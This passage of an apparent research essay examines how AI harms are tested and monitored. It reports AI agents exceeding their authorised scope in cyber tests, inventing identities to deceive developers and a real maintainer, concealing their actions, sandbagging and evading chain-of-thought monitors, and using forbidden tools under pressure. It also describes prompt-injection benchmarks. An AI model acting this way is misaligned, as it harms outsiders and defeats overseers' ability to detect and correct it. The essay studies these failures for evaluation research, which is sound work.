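For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090. The printed results would be correct if the two prevalences were swapped, so a mix-up between the rows seems likely.

Correcting for prevalence changes which problem looks biggest, assuming the prevalences are in the right rows. Claude 3 Haiku did worst on violence in the refusal test alone. After the correction, sexual content ranks first, with about 9,000 answered requests per million, six times as many as violence. Self-harm ranks last, with about 11. The number of requests the model answers per million can therefore differ roughly 800-fold between categories, even when its refusal rate exceeds 80% in all of them.

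But a model can answer a request without causing harm. An adult who asks for an erotic story may get one and be no worse off. A model that responds to someone in distress with sympathy and a helpline number hasn't refused either, and its answer may be better than a refusal. Harms also differ in severity, so one answer that encourages suicide could outweigh thousands of crude jokes. A developer could use the calculation to decide which conversations to examine first, but would then need to find out what the answers said and what people did with them.

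The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test questions. Real users may phrase their requests more innocently, or try again after a refusal. The WildChat conversations also involved a different chatbot, whose users may have wanted different things. For some harms, there may be no good estimate of prevalence to put into the formula. Bengio and colleagues find that people clearly use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but that systematic data on how often they do so remains limited.

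### Late warnings, open models and private conversations

The most serious objection is that monitoring usually finds a harm after someone has been exposed to it. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in a day, but an engineered virus can't be recalled once it is spreading. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release when harms spread quickly or can't be reversed. It can still catch early attempts, and a developer can limit the exposure by releasing a model to a few people first, though a small trial is less likely to include the rare user who would cause serious harm.

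Openly released models leave another large gap in monitoring. Once someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer can't see their conversations. Victims can report what happened, but they may not know the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report says publicly available software already reproduces much of the machinery behind campaigns like GTG-1002's. An attacker who paired such software with an open model could avoid any developer's monitoring. Fixed tests have a clear advantage here, because anyone can run them on an open model.

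Monitoring also intrudes on privacy. In its account of the sycophancy problem, OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A monitor might find emotional harm in these conversations, but they are also the ones users would least like a stranger to read. Clustering reduces the intrusion but makes rare harms harder to see. Among 10 million conversations, a one-in-a-million harm would appear about ten times. If analysts could view only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, they would never see those ten as a group. Investigators could find them by reading individual accounts, but that would intrude more on privacy.

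Critics can also point out that monitoring still needs categories. Anthropic sorted its investigations into seven areas, and somebody has to decide whether an unfamiliar pattern is harmful. Services Australia first rated the Medicare break-in as "low" impact, but the deputy prime minister later called it "utterly unacceptable". Another of OpenAI's Australian cases was even harder to classify. OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from a Victorian health agency, and the company said it was unclear how much of that information was meant to be accessible.

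The known cases don't fully support the claim that monitoring finds harms nobody has listed. OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy, and developers were already testing for cyberattack risks when GTG-1002 appeared. Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination is a clearer example, but it comes from medicine, where doctors can examine the patient.

Defenders of monitoring can reasonably reply that analysts can change a monitor's categories later and re-sort the old records, whereas designers choose a test's categories before they collect any results. OpenAI re-sorted its June records after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look. Those records came from training and evaluation, so developers can get some of the same benefit by keeping full logs of their tests and searching them whenever a new kind of harm appears.

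## Whether testing by harm leaves harms untested

Researchers have used several methods to count what AI safety tests cover, and each time they have found large gaps. The counts show which harms get little attention, but explaining why requires other evidence.

### Mostly risks that people already knew about

In an early count, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 (*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, 2024). They recorded which of six broad areas of risk each one concerned, whether it tested text, images, sound or video, and how much it considered the people using the system.

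The great majority of the evaluations tested only text. The team found four evaluations of audio and none of video, although models could already produce convincing voices and music. Malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and economic and environmental harm had few evaluations. Most evaluations also covered a model's output in isolation instead of measuring what happened when people used the model.

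Even the best-covered area, toxicity and unfair representation, was tested more narrowly than its 95 evaluations suggest. Of these, 23% measured bias by checking which jobs a model associated with men and which with women. Rauh and colleagues trace this partly to the reuse of existing tests. Winogender and Winobias were designed for the narrow problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but developers adopted them as general tests of social bias, and researchers then copied the idea for image models. Age, religion and disability got much less attention, apparently because there were no convenient tests for them.

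That review is nearly three years old. More recently, Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks to see how much the designers already knew about the risks they were testing for. They searched major AI conferences and preprints for words such as "safety", "fairness" and "red teaming" alongside "benchmark", and checked the results by hand. They coded the benchmarks in batches and stopped finding new patterns after 160, but continued to 210 to make sure. A second team member checked each person's coding.

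| What the designers knew | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They knew the risk and how it arises | 170 | Established prompts that provoke toxic text |
| They knew the risk but not all its forms | 33 | Software that invents new ways around safeguards |
| Other fields understood the risk, but safety testers had overlooked it | 5 | Worse performance on unfamiliar kinds of data |
| Nobody had foreseen the risk | 2 | Herding among AI agents that interact |

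So 81% of the benchmarks tested for known risks in known forms. This is less damning than it sounds, because a benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks, and it's hard to write tasks for a risk you haven't thought of. A review of benchmarks also leaves out most cyber ranges, laboratory trials and monitoring. The review stopped when no new patterns appeared, which is a good way to find the types of benchmark that exist but a poor way to estimate how common each type is. Yu and colleagues treat their exact counts as indicative.

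They also found flaws that are harder to excuse. In 143 of the 210 benchmarks, the model answers only a single message, although the designers could have written longer conversations. Only 72 explicitly state which risks they uncover. Someone whose model scores well on one of the other 138 has to work out which risks the score doesn't cover.

One of the two exceptions in the last row also shows that a developer may not test for a harm even after researchers have found it. Perez and colleagues had language models write new tests, and discovered sycophancy among other unexpected behaviours. Well after that, OpenAI launched a sycophantic update to GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy.

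None of this counts directly against testing by harm. A benchmark for a known risk goes in the same row of the coding scheme whether it comes from a specialist biology team or a general team that covers every subject.

### Social harms in developers' release reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* covers seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. These subjects mostly fall outside developers' safety frameworks.

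The published version draws on 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 other evaluation sources, which it describes as third-party. An earlier preprint used the same number of release reports but only 183 other sources. Those 183 included 13 that came entirely from developers and 18 in which developers tested other companies' models as well as their own, so "third-party" is probably a slight simplification.

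The researchers scored each source from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (results detailed enough to understand). The table shows how many release reports contained nothing on each subject and how many outside evaluations the researchers recorded. One outside source can evaluate many models, so the second column adds up to far more than 248.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing | Outside evaluations |
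|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as toxic text | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders provide some of the information about bias and sensitive content that developers don't report. But they can provide little about labour, because only the developer knows how many people it hired to label data, where they live and what it asked them to read.

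The preprint also gives average scores of 0.72 for developers and 2.62 for outsiders, but these exaggerate the difference because developers got a zero for every subject their reports left out, while outside studies were included only if they had evaluated one of the subjects. The main search for papers also kept only peer-reviewed work. The share of reports that omit each subject is more informative.

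Even those shares measure only reporting, and a developer may have run a test without publishing it. The researchers also left out reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because those reports mostly cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. The figures are good evidence that developers neglect social harms in their public reporting, but they don't show whether anyone neglects biological weapons or loss of control.

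### General tests that miss severe harms

In *Bench-2-CoP*, a study of benchmarks and severe harms, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort 194,955 benchmark questions among 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the EU's Code of Practice. They checked the model's sorting against human labels on a sample of 597 questions.

No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions relevant to the Code tested a model's tendency to make things up, 31.2% tested for unreliable performance, and about 7% covered everything else.

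The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. The questions came from six benchmarks, and two of them supplied 89%. MMLU had 115,700 questions on academic and professional subjects, and BBQ had 58,492 on social bias. Neither was designed to test, for example, whether a model can copy itself to another server. OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity specialist, which Prandi and colleagues noted but did not include in their analysis.

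The result therefore shows that general tests miss severe harms, which is a point in favour of specialists, but it doesn't show that specialists miss them too. METR and Apollo Research both work on risks related to loss of control. A year later, Emmerson and colleagues found public benchmarks they could use for all four of the Code's specified risks, though some of the coverage was thin. Prandi and colleagues' data do support their conclusion that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own.

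### A list that stays the same in every language

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes a more direct case against fixed lists. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, argues that an automated attacker searches the list of harms it is given, so even a very thorough search can fail to reveal that a harm is missing from the list. The argument is a reply to people who conclude that human testers are becoming unnecessary because automated attackers now find more weaknesses than human testers do on several standard benchmarks.

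He compares this with two older fields, cryptography and medicine. Cryptographers spent years judging systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Researchers from other backgrounds later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a computer's calculations. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. The devices gave normal readings for dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

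In both fields, the experts were competent at what they tested, and outsiders or overlooked patients revealed what the experts hadn't tested. This is a good reason to worry about any closed group of specialists, but merging several groups with similar backgrounds wouldn't necessarily help.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment. He took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and translated them by machine into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He put them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and had another small model label the answers. He then dropped 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability instead of safety: the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. (Incompetence may also have made one model look safer in Farsi in the international joint exercise.)

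The model gave no unsafe answers to the remaining 75 requests in English. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%), with five to eight in each language. Gaikwad reports a 0.0013 probability that a difference this large would occur by chance. That figure is probably too low, because the 375 requests are the same 75 translated into five languages, so they aren't independent. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, and errors in translation or labelling could account for some of the difference.

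Even if the result holds up, it supports a narrower claim than the argument makes. Every harmful request was already on HarmBench's list, and only the language changed. Gaikwad found that a test for known harms gives misleading results under different conditions, but didn't find a harm that had no category. The check took about two hours on a laptop, so shared automated tools could close this gap with little computing time once someone thought to test in Yoruba.

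He also has reason to doubt monitoring. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they tend to miss harms to people whom English-speaking journalists don't write about. Developers who rely on these databases to correct their tests could miss the same harms that the tests missed.

### What experts worry about and what testers test

Counting tests doesn't show which missing ones matter. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

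If organisations carried on much as they were, the experts expected the most severe harm from five risks:

- dangerous capabilities in AI systems
- competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems
- weapons and cyberattacks
- centralisation of power
- false information

They put the average chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and from competition at 16.6%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable but harder to count, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds might not be equivalent. A $100 billion loss seems much more likely than a million deaths, so the ranking is probably more useful than the percentages.

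Testers give a lot of attention to the first and third risks on that list. False information gets partial coverage, since many tests check whether a model makes things up but few examine how false claims spread. Competition and centralised power get hardly any coverage. The experts also thought that environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, would each still have a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if people took practical steps to reduce them. Yet most release reports contained nothing about environmental impact.

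Part of this mismatch exists because testing models reveals little about some harms, not because evaluators have neglected them. An auditor could find out whether a developer is rushing a release by looking at the company's decisions, but no question put to the model would reveal it. Economists can study unemployment using data on jobs. An institute with a broad remit would still learn little about either by running more tests on models.

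### Which kinds of gap the studies found

The five kinds of coverage gap from the first section have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Kind of gap | Evidence that it exists | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| No category for the harm | Developers' frameworks omit centralised power and labour conditions | Tests of a model can't measure some of these harms |
| Harm falls between categories | No count | The studies mostly sorted material under separate headings |
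| No valid test | An interviewee told researchers that some kinds of bias have no evaluations | The interviews weren't meant to be representative |
| Unrepresentative conditions | 143 of 210 benchmarks use single messages, and unsafe answers rose outside English | The language experiment used one small model |
| No independent test | Outsiders recorded no evaluations of labour conditions, and developers ran 68% of the tests in system cards | Counts of tests ignore how much work each one took |

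The second row matters most for this debate. Dividing work by harm is most likely to miss harms that need two or three specialists at once, and none of the studies looked for these systematically. An attack that combined persuasion, hacking and biology would have appeared, if at all, as separate entries under three headings. The Delphi study's list of risks has the same limitation, because its compilers put each documented risk under the single heading that fitted best.

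Rauh and colleagues give an example of a harm that separate checks could miss. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk, but beside a picture of a group of people it may be harassment. Separate text and image checkers could pass both the caption and the picture. Rauh and colleagues also found few evaluations of combined text and images. This makes it plausible, by analogy, that combinations of harms go untested too, but the finding does not measure that.

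The evidence is strongest for gaps caused by testing under unrepresentative conditions. These gaps can arise however testers divide their work. Gaikwad's use of a laptop suggests that closing them with shared software would take fairly few resources.

### Other explanations for the gaps

A harm that no team works on usually has no test either, but that doesn't show which gap came first. The team may be missing because there is no money for it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that funding is concentrated, which makes this explanation at least plausible. The Founders Pledge grants also fit it, since they produced a task force on manipulation without anyone having to abandon testing by harm.

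Developers' incentives explain several gaps better than their organisation does. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* quotes one person at a for-profit developer as saying that companies run these evaluations if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That person also said their company downplayed bias because of the political climate. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad.

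Changes in scores over time suggest that the gaps in reporting don't come from how companies divide their testing. Google's 2021 report on its GLaM model got the top score of 3 for environmental costs, but its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 got 0. Google evidently knew how to report these costs, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Meta kept the top score for environmental costs with Llama 4, but its score for bias fell from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4. It would be odd for a company to keep up one social subject and drop another if the division of testing caused the gaps.

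Some gaps exist because only the developer has the data, which is the obvious explanation for the lack of outside evaluations of labour. Missing data also limits evaluations of environmental costs, and sometimes the developer doesn't have the data either. An interviewee at a non-profit developer explained that the emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on where the data centre is, and that some companies renting out computing power won't give even a zip code. Neither a specialist team nor a shared platform can do much without that information.

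Much of the remaining gap exists because some harms are hard to measure. An interviewee pointed out that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most other subjects, and developers also report on it most often. Privacy is harder to measure, and 83% of release reports contain nothing on it. But effort can overcome some of this difficulty. Yu and colleagues, a team of five, built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took the frequency of each problem from a national survey and its severity from a clinical scale, and included hints, role-play and longer conversations as well as direct requests for help. Their automated marker agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled answers, which is imperfect but much better than having no test.

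Funding, incentives, private data and difficulty therefore explain the social gaps at least as well as the division by harm does, and they explain the gaps on environmental impact and labour better. MMLU, a general benchmark, has no harm categories, yet it contained nothing on evading human oversight. It wasn't designed to test for that, but the omission suggests that removing the categories doesn't by itself lead anyone to test for more harms.

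Dividing tests by harm could still make neglect last longer. Suppose a company chooses four harms because regulators and funders care about them, then hires a team for each. Each team will have reasons to ask for a bigger budget for its own harm, and nobody's job will depend on arguing for a fifth. Five years later, the original reasons for choosing those harms may be gone, but the four teams will still be there. I expect this happens in some companies, though none of the coverage studies measured it.

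### A comparison that would tell

A fair comparison would give two sets of evaluation teams the same money, time, computing power and model access, and staff of similar skill. Organisers would randomly assign half the teams to divide their work by harm. The other half would keep their specialists but share logs, plan tests together and set aside some time for open-ended searching.

The organisers would also need to know which harmful behaviours the test models had. They could plant some within the usual categories, some that appear only when a task combines two categories, and some that are on no list. They would then count how many of each kind the teams found, how many false alarms they raised and how much each discovery cost. If the mixed teams did better only on the combined harms, that would support the specific complaint about gaps between categories. If they also did worse on the biological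 harms, that would be a drawback of sharing.

Giving half the teams in each group extra money reserved for unlisted harms could separate the effect of organisation from that of funding. If the money helped both groups and organisation made little difference, funders could leave the teams as they were and pay for more subjects.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose divided teams found 30% of the unlisted harms and mixed teams found 50%. The organisers would need about 93 attempts under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Ten teams under each arrangement, each searching for ten harms, would be just enough if every attempt were independent. But a team's attempts wouldn't be independent, since a good team would tend to find several harms, so the trial would need more teams.

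Researchers could run a cheaper first check using existing records. They could sort the evaluations in system cards by harm, then see whether coverage changes when a funder enters a field or an institute reorganises its teams. Funders and institutes don't make those changes at random, so the results would be weaker evidence than a trial's. But they would concern harms that exist outside an experiment, not just those that a trial's organisers thought to plant.

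## Whether different harms can be measured together

A developer could skip a lot of testing if a model's score for one harm reliably predicted its score for another. For instance, if every model that was good at hacking was equally good at biology, the biology team could learn most of what it wanted to know from a hacking test. The evidence that one score predicts another is better for abilities than for behaviour, but neither kind of prediction is accurate enough to decide close cases.

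### How many scores become one

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index sums up a model's results on many benchmarks in a single number. The method gives each model one value for general ability. It gives each benchmark two values, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−sharpness × (ability − difficulty)))

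Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a sharpness of 1. A model with an ability of 2 should score 50%, one with an ability of 3 should score 73%, and one with an ability of 4 should score 88%. Software adjusts all the values until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as they have enough tests in common to connect them.

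The formula assumes that a model with more ability does better on everything. If a model improves at hacking but not at biology, the formula can only treat the difference as error. The index can therefore summarize a model's overall ability well and still be a poor guide to its ability in one subject.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues used a related method in *Safetywashing*. They found the weighted combination of ordinary benchmarks that captured the most variation between models, then checked how strongly safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. The study is old now, but the warning applies to any pooled score, because the score may partly reflect general ability instead of what it is supposed to measure.

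More recent results also show abilities rising together. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises UK AISI's two years of testing to December 2025. Models solved about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, compared with under 10% two years earlier. Many could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from 5% in 2023, and some beat PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge.

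We would expect this if a general factor mattered, but it is weak evidence that one score can replace another. Foot size and vocabulary both grow as children age, but foot size is a poor guide to which of two eight-year-olds has the larger vocabulary. Developers usually want to compare a new model with a threshold or with the previous model, so they need to know how well a general score predicts small differences.

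### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves out

Suppose the correlation between a general score and a biology score is 0.9, which would be very high. The general score then accounts for 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation in biology scores between models. The typical error in predicting a model's biology score is the square root of the remaining 0.19, or about 0.44 standard deviations.

That error matters little for a model far from a threshold. If the biology score predicted from a model's general score is one standard deviation below the threshold, and the errors follow a bell curve, there is only about a 1% chance that the model is really above it. At 0.3 standard deviations below, the chance is about 25%. A developer who skipped the biology test for four models at that distance would, on average, miss one that had crossed the threshold.

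The prediction also gets worse when the models are similar. Researchers often calculate these correlations across a wide range of models, from small, old ones to the best available, but a release decision usually concerns a model near the top. If the standard deviation of general ability is a third as large among the top models, the variance it explains falls from 0.81 to 0.09. The unexplained variance stays at 0.19, so the general score accounts for 32% of the total variance, and the correlation drops to about 0.57.

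### GPT-6 Astra's uneven improvement

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful recent case because its cyber abilities improved so much over those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved UK AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, while Sol never solved it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a substantial improvement over Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges against real software and hardware, although neither model solved any of the hardest ones.

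Astra made no large gains over Sol on OpenAI's biological benchmarks, according to the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. Someone who had predicted its biology scores from its hacking ability would probably have overestimated them.

The post also concludes from these results that one should lower one's estimate of Astra overall, because the biology scores did not change and it treats those tests as mostly measuring general capability. That is a reasonable way to use a general factor, but the score depends heavily on which tests go into it. A developer would conclude that Astra was a large advance or a modest one depending on whether it gave more weight to the cyber or the biology results.

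Refusals complicate the comparison, because models that refuse some biology questions can look less capable than they are. The post suggests that the few large gains in biology were artefacts of how OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Astra is also only one model, so its results can't establish how often hacking and biology capabilities diverge.

Even two models with the same score in one subject can differ in ways that matter. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than two and a half times the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI also didn't measure how much either model would help a human attacker, which is the main concern in many threat models.

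Persuasion is probably the harm that a general score measures least well. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over elite debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The limit didn't make the model less intelligent, so a general index would have given it the same score with and without the limit, even though the limit decided whether it beat the debaters.

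### Models that recognise a test

Testers might have more reason to pool their work on behaviour that can distort any evaluation. If a model recognises a test, it may hide an ability, behave better than usual, or treat the situation as unreal and behave worse.

Agents in a sandbox can find many clues about who is running them. In April 2026 UK AISI's *Blog* reported that the institute had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A team running agents on the same platform could have had this problem whichever harm it was testing for.

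Developers mostly look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. This method catches only what the model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform and evade the monitors, it could do so undetected. Remarks about testing could therefore become less frequent even if models were getting better at recognising tests.

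The remarks can be hard to count, too. An automated tester may rewind a conversation after the model says it suspects a test, then try a different message. Suppose the model voices suspicion in the first of four versions but not in the other three. The rate is 0% if testers count only the last version, 25% if they average all four, and 100% if they count suspicion in any version. Two teams would have to use the same rule to compare their figures.

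A common measure of awareness could show every team that its results are doubtful, but not how to correct them, because awareness can skew results in different directions. If a model hides its knowledge of viruses, the biology team will underestimate how much it knows. If a model attacks freely because it thinks a network is fake, the cyber team may overestimate how often it would attack a real one.

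### Opposite results on staying in scope

Acting outside the authorised scope is another problem that affects several teams. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time. It counted as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)). Successful cheating can make a model look like a better hacker than it is, and the attempt is also evidence about loss of control.

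UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, in simulations that touched no live systems. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra also invented identities to deceive simulated developers. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

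Astra often requested permission first, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that counted requests for permission would have made Astra look like the most careful of the three.

OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion, writing in its system card that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

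Both findings could be correct. Most coding tasks probably give a model little reason to attack anyone, while a hard cyber task gives it a goal it may be able to reach only by breaking the rules. UK AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so it reflects skill as well as inclination. A model that tried as often but was worse at hacking would have a lower rate. The institute considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its own results too. In September, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

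This disagreement makes pooling look less promising. The two organisations measured something with the same name in the same two models, and a single combined score for "staying in scope" would have hidden that their results differed.

### One design in four fields

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of test to biology, chemistry, cyber and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources without permission. The researchers wrote 979 scenarios, mostly with the help of language models, and had human reviewers check them. In each scenario, the model has a task and two simulated tools meant to achieve the same result, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and explain the harm it would cause.

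The safe tool always returns an error that the model can't fix, and the model then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. With six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, money and threats to replace the model, there are 5,874 tasks in all. The score is the share of tasks in which the model ever uses the forbidden tool. Because both tools are simple to use, the score should depend more on what the model is willing to do than on its knowledge of, say, chemistry.

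Across twelve models from 2025 and earlier, the average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the dangerous tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, it rose to 64.2%. The models nearly always said, when asked, that they weren't allowed to use the tools. These are the results under pressure, with the original names, for the eight proprietary models:

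| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 4.3% | 10.3% | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 12.9% | 27.7% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 28.2% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 63.8% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.7% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
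| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 21.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues stress that weaknesses are specific to each field, and the levels do differ a lot. All eight models used the forbidden tool more often in cyber than in biology. But models that used it more often in one field also tended to use it more often in the other. The correlation between the biology and cyber scores across the eight models works out at about 0.91.

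This is the best evidence here for measuring behaviour across harms, and it also illustrates the problem with thresholds. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini have similar biology scores, at 3.7% and 4.3%, but o4-mini's cyber score is nearly twice Claude Sonnet 4's. A developer that set a 20% limit for cyber but tested only biology would have treated the two models alike, although Claude Sonnet 4 was under the limit and o4-mini was well over it.

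General ability barely predicted this behaviour, which had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Sehwag and colleagues describe the direction of the correlation inconsistently, but one that small would explain about 1% of the variation whether it is positive or negative. At least among these models, then, an index of capability can't replace a test of propensity.

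The consistency between fields may partly come from the test itself. All four fields use the same broken tool, warnings and rising pressure with a different story, so a model that handles this set-up badly will do so in every field. The test offers only a dangerous tool and one that always fails, while real software usually offers more choices. The models tested were also at least a generation behind Astra, which might be more likely to notice that the situation was artificial.

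### When the ranking changes with the benchmark

Results look much less consistent when the method changes along with the harm. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran or collected results for twelve models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email hijack the agent.
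- ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules to meet a performance target.

They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark puts the models in the same order. W was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed less than expected by chance, though the difference was not statistically significant. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

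Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent kinds of safety. If the benchmarks do measure independent kinds, the average of the four scores would mean little, and a developer could improve it by dropping the benchmark its model did worst on.

Some of the disagreement between the rankings is probably noise, however. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranks them. On AgentHarm, each model faced only 50 tasks, and six models scored between 4% and 10%, too close to rank reliably.

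Different harms can't explain all of it either, because AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same one. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on AgentDojo, meaning the hidden instructions worked essentially every time, and 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo scores are real because models ranked in much the same order in four of its workplace settings. But the rankings would be just as consistent if the scale were accidentally reversed, so somebody should check for a scoring error. Reversing the AgentDojo scale would change the study's strongest correlation, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, from −0.53 to +0.53.

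AgentDojo and PropensityBench both produced fairly stable rankings when the method stayed the same and only the setting changed. Testers can't tell from this whether a tendency to misbehave carries over from one harm to another or whether a familiar kind of test brings out the same reaction. To find out, they would need to test each of several harms by several methods and see whether a model's results follow the harm, the method or neither.

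### A cyber test that produced manipulation

Separate scores are least informative about harms that combine several skills. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its hacking attempts and half of its persuasion attempts. If an attack needs both, its success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the two successes never coincide, to 50%, if they always do. The rate would be 25% only if the two were independent. Averaging the scores doesn't narrow this range.

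UK AISI came across a real combination of this kind by accident in July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs, and gave the models live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

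In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

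The agent chose by itself to use deception to finish a technical task, in a test that nobody had designed to measure manipulation. If an agent on a cyber range deceived a stranger but didn't reach its target, the attempt would count only as a failure. A persuasion experiment like Hackenburg and colleagues' would probably also have missed this behavior, because the researchers tell the model to persuade someone.

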